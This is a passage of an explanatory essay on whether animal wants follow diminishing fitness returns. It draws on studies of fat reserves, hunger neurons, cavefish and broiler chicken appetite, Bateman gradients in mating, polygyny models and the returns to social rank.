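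Other results fit less well. Zebra finches don't gain weight when their food becomes unpredictable. Starlings gained weight when an unpredictable schedule cut their feeding time by 29% but lost weight when the cut was 40%, possibly because they couldn't get enough food. In another experiment, starlings that lost access to food for four hours at the same time every day gained as much weight as those that lost it at random times. That might mean gaps in feeding, rather than unpredictability, cause the weight gain, unless the birds never learned the schedule.

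Speakman is more sceptical. He cites several experiments in which birds lost fat when only the predictability of their food changed, and a review of 178 studies in which researchers gave wild mammals extra food. If fat is insurance against shortage, a reliable extra supply should make animals leaner, but the most common result was that they got heavier. The review is weaker evidence than it first appears, because extra food changes not only predictability but also the total supply and the time animals have to spend foraging in danger, which Speakman himself mentions as a possible explanation. In Higginson and colleagues' account, the best level of reserves can rise when food becomes more plentiful.

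Speakman himself proposes that fat mainly protects animals while they are ill. Sick animals tend to stop eating, and they may be poor at finding food or escaping predators if they forage. He and his collaborators infected red grouse with a parasitic worm. Sixteen days later, the infected birds ate over 30% less than uninfected ones and used 83% less energy moving about.

Which explanation is right may not matter much for the argument about satiation. Long illnesses, like long famines, are presumably rarer than short ones, so extra fat would have diminishing returns either way. But illness can't easily explain why starlings gained weight within a week of a change in their feeding schedule, so it's unlikely to be the only reason for storing fat. Some evidence fits several explanations. Tits in Britain and Ireland have become lighter in winter as the climate has warmed, according to *Long‐term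 declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*. They may need less fat as a reserve for cold nights, or less as insulation.

The evidence that predators keep fat down is stronger, though it has a gap. Most studies find that birds and small mammals, such as mice and voles, carry less fat when there are more predators around. Extra weight seems to make flying harder. Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, note that it impairs flight more steeply in mallards than in small songbirds, relative to their lean mass. But Speakman reports that the birds predators kill are no fatter than the others, and in some studies they are leaner. This might be because many victims are young or sick, and so light for other reasons. To get around this problem, some experimenters have attached extra weight, such as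 radio transmitters, to healthy animals. Death rates rose in some of those studies but not in others.

### One limit or two?

Speakman also disagrees with Higginson and colleagues about what the body regulates. He proposes two "intervention points". An animal whose fat drops below the lower point gets hungry and saves energy, and one whose fat rises above the upper point does the opposite. Between them is a "zone of indifference", where the body doesn't respond to changes in fat. Americans gain about 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms on average over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards, which is hard to explain if the body maintains one exact weight.

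Higginson and colleagues object that an animal should never be indifferent to its level of reserves, because today's reserves always affect tomorrow's risk of starving or meeting a predator. In their model, a second threshold appears only when switching activities is dangerous, and the two thresholds move together. Speakman replies that many animals can switch between feeding and resting instantly and without penalty. He also claims that the model's animal would keep getting fatter forever if foraging were no more dangerous than resting. That seems to be a mistake, since predation risk in the model rises with reserves during every activity, so a lighter animal would still be safer.

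His better argument is that the deaths that fat prevents and the deaths that it causes could nearly cancel out over a wide range. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, give the formula from his model. Leaving out two constants that they set to zero, the death rate at fatness F is

a·e^(−bF) + c·e^(gF)

where the first part is deaths from disease, which fall as fat increases, and the second is deaths from predators, which rise. They give two sets of values for a, b, c and g, and the results are easy to calculate. All of the units are arbitrary.

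| Fatness | Death rate, strong effects of fat | Death rate, weak effects of fat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Both versions have their lowest death rate at a fatness of about 5. When fat has strong effects, moving three units from that level raises the death rate by 31% if the animal is leaner and 26% if it is fatter, so selection should hold animals close to it. When the effects are weak, the same change raises the death rate by less than 4% in either direction. There is still a single best level, as Higginson and colleagues say, but selection may not be strong enough to produce a body that defends it. So the disagreement is partly about how flat the curve is. Wu and Xu object that nothing outside the model determines its parameter values, so it can fit almost any result.

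A fall in the danger from predators is a better test. Higginson and colleagues predict that both limits should then rise, while Speakman predicts that only the upper one should change. He thinks the danger fell for human ancestors about two million years ago, when larger groups, tools and fire protected them from big cats. In his account, selection then stopped holding the upper limit down, and random mutation moved it by different amounts in different families. This is difficult to check so long afterwards. Living animals whose appetites have changed under altered selection, such as cavefish and meat chickens, are easier to study.

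### How a body knows when to stop

A threshold on reserves describes what a good policy would do, but meals don't end when reserves reach a threshold. Speakman's group scanned six mice every two hours for a day and found that their body fat barely changed. It fell in the first four hours after the lights went out, when the mice were eating most. If low body fat kept mice eating, they would have got hungrier as they ate.

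Speakman compares fat to a savings account, and the food in the gut and the carbohydrate stored in the liver and muscles to a current account, on which day-to-day feeding depends. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which encourages feeding. As the gut fills, ghrelin falls, and hormones that inhibit feeding, including cholecystokinin and peptide YY, rise, as do signals from the stretching of the stomach. Higginson and colleagues likewise accept that what an animal eats depends directly on hormones and the food in front of it, and only indirectly on its fat.

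Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to how much fat there is, and leptin acts on two neighbouring groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. POMC cells release a substance that reduces eating by acting on melanocortin receptors, while AgRP cells release a protein that blocks this action. Leptin makes POMC cells more active and AgRP cells less active, so an animal with plenty of fat should be less inclined to eat. Mice and the few people who can't make leptin eat far more than normal and become very fat, and giving them leptin reverses much of this.

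The system is lopsided, though. Speakman and Elmquist describe how a drop in leptin makes an animal much hungrier and reduces the energy it uses, while extra leptin only modestly reduces eating in an animal that already has a normal amount. They see this as evidence for a lower intervention point. The lopsided survival curve would also lead us to expect it, since running short is much more dangerous than having a bit too much.

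AgRP cells, often called hunger neurons, are the clearest example of a signal that anticipates a need. According to *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat, within minutes, about as much as it would after a night without food. Silencing them makes a mouse stop eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes how researchers used to assume that these cells simply followed hormone levels in the blood, becoming active during a fast and quietening as eating brought the hormones back to normal.

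When researchers recorded from the cells in awake mice, they found instead that the cells became quiet within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, often before its first bite, and stayed quiet for the whole meal. No nutrients had been absorbed when the cells went quiet, so they couldn't have been responding to nutrients. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* adds that the response also depended on how palatable and energy-rich the food was. The usual interpretation is that the cells are predicting the calories about to arrive.

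Hunger neurons seem to change their activity ahead of energy needs as well as meals. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, researchers cooled a mouse's platform from 30°C to 14°C within a minute, and the mouse's hunger neurons quickly became more active, presumably well before the cold had used up much of its energy.

Digestion is slow, so it helps an animal to predict when it has eaten enough. If it stopped only once enough nutrients had reached its blood, it would eat far too much and might spend longer exposed to predators.

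A mouse's hunger neurons go quiet as soon as food appears, but the mouse still eats. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this to NPY, a chemical messenger from these neurons that keeps working after they stop firing. The mouse can therefore still want food, and signals from the gut have to end the meal. The early drop in firing predicts satiation, and the prediction can be wrong. If it relies on smell and on memories of similar foods, as seems likely, a mouse should misjudge a food that smells richer than it is, at least until it has eaten that food a few times.

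## Appetite in cavefish and meat chickens, where the returns to eating changed

If animals stop eating because further food benefits them less and less, satiation should weaken or begin later in animals whose ancestors benefited from eating more. A Mexican fish that colonised caves and chickens bred for meat allow a rough test of this prediction.

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, lives in rivers in southern Texas and northeastern Mexico, and a blind form lives in about 30 caves. *Astyanax surface and cave fish morphs* (Jeffery, 2020) dates the split between the two forms to within the past 200,000 years. They can still interbreed, so researchers can cross them to see how offspring inherit a trait. Plants and algae can't grow in the dark, so cavefish live on whatever bats drop or floods wash in. *Fat Fish Illuminate Human Obesity* (Dutchen) describes annual cycles of starvation and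 binge-eating.

To see why this should matter for appetite, suppose that a food shortage continues into the next day with probability 0.9 in a river and 0.98 in a cave (both numbers are invented). A fish with reserves for n days starves if the shortage lasts longer than that, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ in the river and 0.98ⁿ in the cave.

| Days of reserves | Chance of starving in a river shortage | Chance of starving in a cave shortage |
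|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 90 | under 0.01% | 16% |
| 120 | under 0.01% | 9% |

Increasing reserves from 30 days to 60 saves a river fish in about 4% of shortages and a cavefish in about 25%. The benefit of extra reserves levels off in both places, but at much larger reserves in the cave. We should therefore expect cavefish to eat until they are fatter than river fish, but still to get full. The argument doesn't settle how a fish reaches 60 days of reserves, since one with 30 days could get there without eating more, by burning energy half as fast.

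### Which cavefish overeat

Aspiras, Rohner and colleagues (2015), in *Melanocortin 4 receptor mutations contribute to the adaptation of cavefish*, compared laboratory-bred fish from a river population and three caves. To measure appetite, they let fish eat freely for a week, then gave each one a weighed portion of worms and later weighed what was left. In a separate test, they weighed fish before and after two months without food. The appetite figures below are milligrams of worms eaten per day, adjusted for the fish's build.

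| Population | Appetite when well fed | Weight lost in two months without food |
|---|---|---|
| River | 114 | the standard for comparison |
| Tinaja cave | 276 | about half as much as river fish |
| Molino cave | higher than river fish, in a three-day test | about half as much as river fish |
| Pachón cave | no detectable difference from river fish | about half as much as river fish |

Fish from two of the three caves overate, and the Tinaja fish ate about 2.4 times as much as river fish. The one-day test had only six fish in each group. The fasting test measured weight loss, so it doesn't show how long each population could survive without food. But a fish that loses weight half as fast should last much longer on the same reserves.

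The appetite of Tinaja fish also seems to depend much less on how recently they have eaten. River fish ate far more after several weeks without food. Well-fed Tinaja fish already ate about as much as those hungry river fish, and fasting didn't make them eat more. They ate roughly as if they were always coming out of a famine, which in a cave they often would be. Their ancestors probably had little experience of a constant supply of food like the laboratory's three meals a day.

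Pachón fish are harder to interpret. They ate no more than river fish, and fasting didn't raise their appetite either, perhaps because a month without food is less of a hardship for a fish that loses weight so slowly. Yet they carried about 2.7 times as much fat, relative to protein, as river fish did, compared with about five times as much for Tinaja fish. Like the starlings with interrupted food, they held larger reserves without eating more. Jeffery lists low metabolic rates among the adaptations of cavefish, which may help explain this.

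To explain the difference between the caves, Aspiras and colleagues suggest that food may be less scarce in Pachón cave, where bats roost above the water and plant debris washes in, or that the fish cope with scarcity in some other way. If food is more plentiful there, the argument predicts the difference. If it isn't, the argument holds only if saving energy served the Pachón fish as well as overeating would have. Both explanations are reasonable, but because the argument can fit either one, the difference gives it little support until someone measures the food supply.

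The harm from being fat may have changed too. Tinaja fish have enlarged, fatty livers, but in preliminary work Aspiras and colleagues saw no obvious difference in their health or lifespan. A cavefish may therefore gain more than a river fish from extra fat and also suffer less from it. Either change would raise the amount it should eat before stopping, and the appetite tests can't distinguish between the two.

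### How much one gene explains

POMC cells reduce eating by releasing a hormone called α-MSH. The gene *mc4r* encodes one of its receptors, the melanocortin 4 receptor. Aspiras and colleagues found three differences between the Tinaja and river versions of this gene, at positions that hardly vary among other animals. One of these positions is also altered in some people with obesity.

In cultured cells, the Tinaja version of the receptor gave a weaker maximum response to a synthetic relative of α-MSH than the other version did, though both responded to the same range of doses. The Tinaja receptor apparently detects the hormone normally but passes on less of the signal, which makes it a good candidate for a faulty satiety signal.

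Aspiras and colleagues tested the gene's effect in living fish from the Pachón population, some of which carry the Tinaja version. Three-month-old fish with two copies of it ate 309 milligrams over a week, after the same adjustment for build, and fish from the same cross with one copy ate 258. The fish with two copies also lost less weight in a three-week fast. The second copy therefore raised food intake by about 20% in this test, whereas Tinaja fish eat about 140% more than river fish. The difference was detectable only when the test ran for a week, and there was none in fish more than a year old. Most of the Tinaja appetite must come from other genes.

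Later work suggests that part of the adaptation to caves lies in the gut. In *Genetic mapping of metabolic traits in the blind Mexican cavefish* (2021), Riddle, Aspiras and colleagues crossed river and Pachón fish, bred the hybrids with each other, and gave over 200 of the offspring the same 6 milligrams of food a day for four months. Small fish tended to gain weight on this ration and large ones to lose it. Allowing for size, fish with a longer hindgut gained more. The traits they measured mapped to several regions of the genome, and some of the genes there showed signs of selection. Because every fish had the same ration, the study could not show whether appetite differed.

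*Neural Melanocortin Receptors in Fish* (Ji and Tao, 2026) reviews experiments that alter *mc4r* in other species. Red crucian carp with one disabled copy ate more, grew larger and stored more fat around their organs. Channel catfish with edited copies also grew faster, and needed less feed per unit of growth. The gene therefore seems to influence how fish use food as well as how much they want. Ji and Tao caution against assuming that it works in every fish as it does in mammals.

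Zebrafish offer a cleaner test of whether losing a satiety signal is enough to cause overeating. For *Depletion of Alpha-Melanocyte-Stimulating Hormone Induces Insatiable Appetite and Gains in Energy Reserves* (2021), Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues produced two lines of zebrafish that lacked α-MSH but still made most of the other hormones that the body cuts from the same precursor protein. They offered week-old larvae fluorescent prey for an hour and a half, then measured the fluorescence in their guts. The two lines had eaten 2.28 and 2.03 times as much as normal larvae. When the researchers injected a synthetic version of α-MSH into the brains of larvae that lacked it, those larvae ate normal amounts.

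The title's "insatiable" goes beyond this result, since a fish that eats twice as much in 90 minutes may still stop eating. Losing α-MSH also doesn't guarantee overeating. Hsieh and colleagues made a third line that lacked α-MSH and most of the other hormones from the precursor, and its larvae did not eat noticeably more than normal ones. Some of the other missing hormones may affect appetite in the opposite direction, so that the losses roughly cancelled.

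Losing a satiety signal also affects hunger. In the zebrafish mutants, the gene for the hunger hormone ghrelin was much more active. Because a fault in one system can show up in the other, it is hard to tell from an animal's overeating whether its satiety is weaker or its hunger is stronger. The difference matters less for the evolutionary argument, which requires only that the desire for food stay strong for longer.

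### Did selection favour the change?

A weakened satiety signal might have spread in caves because it helped the fish, or only because it stopped harming them. If a fish rarely gets enough food to overeat, selection does little to preserve the mechanism that would stop it, and random mutations can gradually disable that mechanism. Biologists call this relaxed selection. If it explains the weakened signal, different caves should have different faults, and some fish should still carry the working gene.

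The *mc4r* gene doesn't follow that pattern. Aspiras and colleagues sequenced it in fish from nine caves. In eight of the caves, all 42 fish had two copies of the altered version, though Molino fish had only two of its three mutations. The ninth cave, Pachón, had both versions. Among 114 river fish, seven carried the altered version, one of them with two copies, so it made up about 3.5% of the copies in that sample. It was probably already present but rare in the fish that first entered the caves.

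If a mutation doesn't affect fitness, its chance of eventually taking over a population equals its starting frequency. If that was 3.5%, the chance of it taking over in both Tinaja and Molino, which river fish colonised independently, is about 0.035 × 0.035, or 1 in 800. This estimate is crude, because the frequency may have been different when the caves were colonised, and some of the copies in rivers today may have come from escaped cavefish. But river fish also get into the caves and bring the working version with them, so something seems to keep removing it.

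Selection may have acted on a neighbouring gene and carried the *mc4r* mutations along. Aspiras and colleagues can't exclude this, but they think it less likely because the altered receptor has been shown to work less well. The sample is also small, with one fish from each of three caves. Positive selection on *mc4r* still looks more likely than relaxed selection, but that doesn't settle the question for the other genes that contribute to the Tinaja appetite.

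### Birds that breeders chose for growth

Breeders choose which meat chickens will have offspring, and they select for strong appetite and fast growth (Weaver, Bielke and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of feed and water provision strategies on broiler breeder pullet*). According to Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, growth increased by over 400% between 1957 and 2005, and modern birds can reach slaughter weight in under six weeks. Farmers generally kill them at six to eight weeks, so the birds don't live long enough to get an illness that overeating would cause at six months.

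Some of the harm appears sooner. Riber and Wurtz report more leg disorders, more heart disease and more deaths among fast-growing birds. In one comparison, 27 to 39% of the birds in three fast-growing breeds were obviously lame, compared with 10% in a slower-growing one. Breeders have also selected against one of the leg disorders, with some success. Extra growth therefore does some harm even in a short life, but much less than it would to a bird that had to survive for years.

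The parents of these birds must survive longer, typically for 60 to 70 weeks, and they inherit the same appetite. If they eat freely they become obese, and Weaver and colleagues list heart disease, bone disorders and poor reproduction among the consequences. Caughey, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Sex differences in basal hypothalamic anorectic and orexigenic gene expression*, cite death rates of up to 31%. Farmers therefore ration them, often to about a third of what they would choose to eat. At 12 weeks, when the restriction is close to its strictest, the rationed birds in Caughey and colleagues' study received 46 grams of feed a day, while birds allowed to eat freely ate 181.

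Eating its fill does a parent bird more harm than good, but it still wants to. This isn't evidence against premise 2, because breeders selected for growth in the first few weeks, not for the parents' long-term health. Rationing also keeps parents from eating themselves to death, so selection has little opportunity to restore their restraint.

Measuring the rationed birds' hunger with food is difficult, because seeing or tasting food can itself increase the want. In *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014) instead gave birds a foraging area that never contained food. They divided 60 young hens of a parent breed into three groups and fed them one, two or three times the standard ration. The largest ration was close to free feeding.

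Each hen stood on a platform at one end of a trough of water, which hens dislike walking through. A platform at the other end was covered in wood shavings, where she could scratch and peck. Dixon and colleagues made the crossing harder in each of eight tests, from half a metre of shallow water to four metres of water deeper than the length of the hens' lower legs. On average, hens on the standard ration kept crossing until test 6.3, while those on double and triple rations kept crossing only until tests 2.3 and 3.0.

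The hungriest hens also crossed fastest and spent the most time foraging on the shavings. At its peak, foraging took up 87% of their time there, compared with 64% for hens on a double ration and 11% for those on a triple one. Dixon and colleagues note that rationed birds are more active in general, which might explain some of the difference. All the hens had learned over several tests that the shavings held no food, but about 60% of the hungriest group were still crossing at the end.

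These results show severe hunger in meat chickens, but hens with nearly as much food as they wanted mostly didn't cross, and those that did hardly searched. Breeding has moved the point at which the birds have had enough without removing it. This fits the argument better than a complete loss of satiation would, since even a bird bred for growth can't usefully eat without limit.

### What changed inside the birds?

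Breeders have changed several traits at once. Caughey and colleagues describe a threefold increase in both growth and feed efficiency, so some of the extra growth comes from using food better rather than from a bigger appetite. A larger gut could also let a bird eat more before it feels full.

In one experiment, Caughey and colleagues added ispaghula husk, a fibre that swells with water, to the ration of some 12-week-old birds for two and a half days. The husk partly filled the birds. Their crops, the pouches in which birds store swallowed food, held 56 grams, compared with 10 grams in birds on the plain ration and 83 grams in birds that could eat freely. They also took all day to finish their food, while birds on the plain ration finished in under an hour. Yet the genes for AgRP and NPY, two of the brain's main hunger signals, were just as active as in birds on the plain ration. In freely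 fed birds, the activity of these genes dropped sharply.

A full crop was therefore not enough to turn off the hunger signals, at least over two and a half days. That makes it less likely that a big gut alone explains the appetite of meat chickens. Birds that ate freely also had larger gizzards and livers than rationed birds after the same period, so a large gut may partly result from eating more.

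There is some evidence for a weaker satiety signal. Caughey and colleagues describe earlier work on the gene for a receptor that responds to the satiety hormone cholecystokinin. The gene lies in the part of the genome that, apart from the sex chromosomes, has the largest effect on chickens' growth. Birds with the high-growth version make less of the receptor and have more active AgRP genes, so here too a weaker satiety signal accompanies a stronger hunger signal.

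A comparison of meat and egg-laying breeds supports the same conclusion. Caughey and colleagues report that when chicks had free access to food, injecting AgRP into the brain made the egg-laying breed eat more but not the meat breed. In both breeds, AgRP could block the effect of injected α-MSH, so the meat chicks had a working satiety pathway. Blocking it may not have made them eat more because it was doing little to restrain their ordinary feeding, or because they were already eating as fast as they could.

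Better comparisons between meat chickens and laying hens would help, but fair ones are hard to make. *Transient behavioral effects of feed restriction in a white feathered laying hen* argues against comparing the breeds directly under feed restriction, because breeders selected meat chickens for appetite and laying hens for egg production. That difference is the one that matters for satiation, but the breeds also differ in growth and body size, and any of these differences could affect how much a bird eats.

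The chickens show that appetite can change within decades when people change the returns to eating. But where breeders select directly for appetite, its increase is weak evidence about diminishing returns, because they would get hungrier birds whether or not the benefits of eating naturally diminish. The cavefish are closer to a test of natural selection, but their main weakness is the small number of cases. Aspiras and colleagues measured appetite in fish from three caves and found overeating in two, but had no measurements of how much food each cave supplied. Researchers could measure both appetite and food supply in more of the roughly 30 caves and see whether the hungriest fish come from the caves where food is scarcest.

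## Mates and status, where returns do not always flatten

The appetites of cavefish and meat chickens suggest that a want can shift when the returns to satisfying it change. But food is the easiest case for the argument, because a body can use only so much of it. Another mate can bring an extra brood, and a step up in rank may be worth most to an animal already near the top. Premise 1, that each further unit adds less fitness, therefore needs separate evidence for mates and for status.

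### Offspring and the number of mates

In 1948 Angus Bateman published experiments on fruit flies and argued that males gain more offspring than females from each additional mate. The Bateman function gives the average number of offspring for individuals with one mate, two mates and so on, so it is a fitness return curve for mates. The Bateman gradient is the slope of the straight line that best fits those points.

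A gradient can't show whether returns diminish. Suppose one species has 10, 20 and 30 offspring with one, two and three mates, and another has 10, 28 and 30. Both have a gradient of 10, but a third mate adds 10 offspring in the first species and only 2 in the second. Satiation depends on the shape of the relationship between mates and offspring, and most studies report only the gradient.

Bateman thought that the sexes differ because females produce far fewer eggs than males produce sperm. Lehtonen (2022), in *Bateman gradients from first principles*, tested whether that difference is enough by itself. In his simplest model, couples release their eggs and sperm into a nest, and one rare individual attracts several partners to its nest instead of one. The same equation gives the number of fertilised eggs whether that individual is male or female. The table shows its results for 10 eggs per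 female and 10,000 sperm per male. In the two columns on the right, sperm find eggs so poorly that one male fertilises only 6.3 of a female's 10 eggs on average.

| Mates | Female's offspring, efficient fertilisation | Male's offspring, efficient fertilisation | Female's offspring, poor fertilisation | Male's offspring, poor fertilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
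| 3 | 10 | 30 | 9.5 | 19.0 |

When fertilisation is efficient, a female reaches her fitness ceiling with one mate, because that mate fertilises all her eggs. For a male, each extra mate would add the same number of offspring until he ran short of sperm. When fertilisation is poor, a female also gains from extra mates, but each one adds less than the last. Lehtonen also found that when others in the population have more mates, a male gains less from each extra mate because his sperm face more competition, but he still gains more than a female does.

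The pattern can reverse in seahorses and pipefish, where males carry the developing young and females can gain more from extra mates. Lehtonen, Parker and Whittington (2024), in *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients*, explain this by the limited space for the brood. Suppose that a female has 100 eggs and that a male's pouch holds 25. She can place 25 eggs with one partner, 50 with two and all 100 with four, so a fifth partner adds nothing, while the male's pouch is full after one mating. Which sex stops gaining from extra mates sooner depends on whether eggs, sperm or space runs out first, so an animal's sex alone doesn't determine its returns to mating.

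### Measured curves and their limits

*The measure and significance of Bateman's principles* (Collet, Dean and colleagues, 2014) reports on 13 captive groups of red junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, each with three males and four females. Researchers watched the birds mate for ten days and used genetic tests to find the parents of 254 embryos. Each additional female with whom a male had young was associated with about 4.2 more embryos for him, while each additional male was associated with about 1.9 more for a female.

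The females' curve peaked at 2.26 mates, close to their average of 2.14. The confidence interval for the peak ran from 0.95 to 6.04, so its position is quite uncertain. Collet and colleagues detected no such curve in males. But males in these groups could have at most four mates, so the experiment could not have revealed a flattening at ten or twenty.

Even the females' peak may not reflect any benefit of mating. Hens with more partners were better layers throughout, whereas their laying should have improved as they gained partners if the partners were the cause. Collet and colleagues then mated 13 hens three times with a single male and, at another time, once with each of three males. The hens laid about as many eggs either way, although the experiment had a 79% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the groups. The best layers probably attracted more males. Because the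 hens mated three times in both conditions, the experiment tested whether having more partners helps, not whether mating more often does.

The males' slope also shrank on closer analysis. Most studies count as mates only the partners with whom an animal had offspring, but 29% of the pairs that Collet and colleagues saw mating produced no embryos together. Including those partners reduced the males' slope to 2.8. It fell to 1.7 after also accounting for how many eggs each female laid and what share of them the male fathered. The return to a male from having another mate, separate from those two factors, was therefore about 40% of what the usual method suggested.

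Gao, van Wijk and colleagues (2020), in *A life-history perspective on sexual selection in a polygamous species*, found a similar contrast in the moth *Heliothis virescens*. They gave some moths a new virgin partner on each of five nights. Males had about 120 more offspring, on average, for each additional mating, with no sign of levelling off, while females had the most offspring with three matings and fewer beyond that. Results varied widely between individuals, and the number of matings accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the males' offspring and 13% in the females'.

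Females may often gain from having more mates. *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* (Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues, 2023) combined 120 estimates from 77 species and found that females with more mates generally have more offspring, with an average correlation of about 0.4. Part of that correlation only reflects the difference between having one mate and having none, but it remained positive in the studies that left out unmated females. As with the junglefowl, most of these estimates can't separate the effect of mating from a male preference for fertile females.

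How fitness is measured can also change the result. Walker, Ewen and colleagues (2014), in *Sexually selected dichromatism in the hihi Notiomystis cincta*, studied 182 birds of a New Zealand species in which most young have a father other than their mother's partner. Each extra mate was associated with 1.9 more fertilised eggs for a male and 0.9 more for a female. When they counted fledglings instead, the figures were 0.7 and 0.6, and the sexes did not detectably differ. Fledglings are a closer measure of fitness than eggs, so counting eggs can overstate a male's returns from extra mates.

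### Satiation with one partner

If wants follow marginal returns, how much an animal wants a particular partner should depend on how many offspring another mating with that partner would add. In the efficient case in the table, a male who has fertilised a female's 10 eggs gains nothing by mating with her again, but would gain 10 offspring with a new female. He should want her less and still want other females as much as before, at least until he runs short of sperm or energy.

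Mating again with the same female can still bring a male more offspring when he has rivals. A junglefowl male who mates repeatedly with one female fathers a larger share of her clutch, and in the moths the last male to mate fathers about two thirds of the offspring on average. Males should therefore lose interest in the same female more slowly where females have several partners.

A new partner can revive a sated animal's interest, which biologists call the Coolidge effect, after a joke about President Calvin Coolidge visiting a farm. Gao and colleagues also kept some pairs together for all five nights. Of the males with a new female every night, 67% mated on all five nights, compared with 31% of the males that stayed with the same one. On the second night, every male with a new partner mated, but only 74% of the others did.

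Gao and colleagues suggest that males may invest less in a female they have already mated with, but note that the female may be the one refusing. A male transfers scent to her during mating, and she may recognise it the next night. The new females were also all virgins, which males of this species choose over mated females, so the males may have been responding to a female's mating history rather than her familiarity.

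In the same experiment, only 14% of females given a new male every night mated on all five nights, compared with 31% of the pairs that stayed together. For a given number of matings, females with new partners also had fewer offspring than females that stayed with one. Of the females with new partners, 81% mated at least three times and 42% mated more than three times, which roughly matches the peak in their offspring at three matings. In this moth, males gained from new partners and kept mating with them, while females didn't gain and slowed down, as premise 2 predicts. Wild females fit the prediction less well, since researchers have found some carrying sperm packets from seven matings.

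Experiments on rats measure the change in wanting more directly. In 1997, Dennis Fiorino and colleagues let male rats mate with one female until they stopped, while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Dopamine rose during mating and returned to about its starting level when the males lost interest. It rose slightly when a new female was placed behind a screen, and further when the males mated with her, though less than it had the first time. This smaller second rise suggests that the satiation was partly specific to the first female and partly general, as expected if a male's sperm is running down.

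Habituation also predicts that interest returns with a new partner, even if she offers no extra offspring. Lloyd and colleagues' test with an unrelated sound could show whether habituation is part of the cause here too. Comparing species might be even more useful. In pipefish with small brood pouches, females gain more from new partners than males do. If satiation follows returns, a new partner should revive the females' interest more, which habituation alone gives no obvious reason to expect.

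### Additional wives

Humans have longer-lasting partnerships, and a man's wives may have to share what he owns. Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2018), in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, studied marriage, wealth and reproduction in 29 populations, from hunter-gatherers to farmers. Leaving out advantages that a man can pass to all his children without dividing them, such as skills, their model makes his fitness proportional to

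n^δ × ((m − cn)/n)^μ

where n is his number of wives, m is his wealth and c is what each marriage costs him. The first part describes what extra wives add if each has the same wealth, and δ = 1 would mean that doubling the wives doubles the offspring. The second part describes the wealth left for each wife, and μ is how much it matters.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1 (Ross and colleagues' average estimate is 0.08). If marriage is free, a second wife raises a man's fitness by 32% of what he had with one, a third by another 23% and a fourth by 19%. His returns diminish but never reach a ceiling. If each marriage costs c, a man with wealth m does best with (m/c) × (δ − μ)/δ wives. A man who could pay for exactly ten marriages does best with eight. If δ were 1, he would do best with nine, so in this example the cost limits his number of wives far more than diminishing returns do. Diminishing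 returns also leave each wife worse off, which matters because the model assumes that women too choose the marriage that is best for them.

Ross and colleagues' estimates of δ were reliably below 1 in all but four populations, which supports premise 1. But in almost all the populations, men who married more often still had more children. Over the range these societies covered, the returns to additional wives diminished but did not reach zero.

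Ross and colleagues counted successive marriages as well as simultaneous ones, so many of the additional wives were second wives after a divorce or a death. They also had to choose a measure of wealth to suit each society, and for most of the hunter-gatherers they used body weight. If healthier or better-connected men both married more often and had more children for other reasons, the true return to an additional wife is lower than the estimate.

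### Why rank is different

An animal's rank is its position relative to others. If one animal moves up, another must move down, so a group can't satisfy its members by producing more rank, as it might by finding more food. The top-ranked animal can't rise further, but it can still increase its fitness by making its position more secure.

Returns to rank can also steepen. In a simple model that primatologists call priority of access, the highest-ranking male mates whenever a female is fertile, the second male mates only when at least two are fertile at once, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one female is fertile on 60% of days, two on 20%, three on 10% and none on the rest. The top male can then mate on 90% of days, the second on 30%, the third on 10% and the fourth on none. Moving from fourth to third adds 10 percentage points, from third to second 20, and from second to first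 60. Each step up is worth more than the one before, which is the opposite of premise 1.

Rank may also increase a male's offspring in more than one way. Collet and colleagues found that male junglefowl with more mates also tended to father a larger share of each mate's clutch, apparently because dominant males could reach more females and mate with each more often. If a step up in rank raises both a male's number of mates and his share of each clutch by half, he has 2.25 times as many offspring (1.5 × 1.5).

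High rank has drawbacks too, and these may also be greatest at the top. Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues studied wild male baboons in Kenya over nine years and reported in 2011 that the top-ranking males had much higher stress hormone levels than the males just below them. Stress hormones are only an indirect sign of lower fitness, and the top males presumably gained extra matings. But an animal in second place could have good reason not to fight for first if those matings didn't make up for the strain.

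For humans, the most relevant evidence is a 2016 analysis by Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi of 288 associations between men's status and their reproductive success in 33 non-industrial societies. Higher-status men had greater reproductive success, but the average correlation was only 0.19, compared with about 0.80 in other primates. The correlation did not differ significantly between hunter-gatherers and societies with farming or herding, so the link may well be old. Like a Bateman gradient, a correlation shows an average relationship, not whether the last step up in status adds more or less to reproductive success than the first.

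### Robson's argument about wealth and rank

When people care about rank, each gain in something else they want, such as wealth, can be worth more than the last, even without a special reward for ranking first. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why people buy both insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which increase it. They proposed that the utility curve flattens as wealth grows, then steepens, then flattens again. Robson (1992) showed in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* that this shape follows naturally if people care about both their wealth and their place in its distribution.

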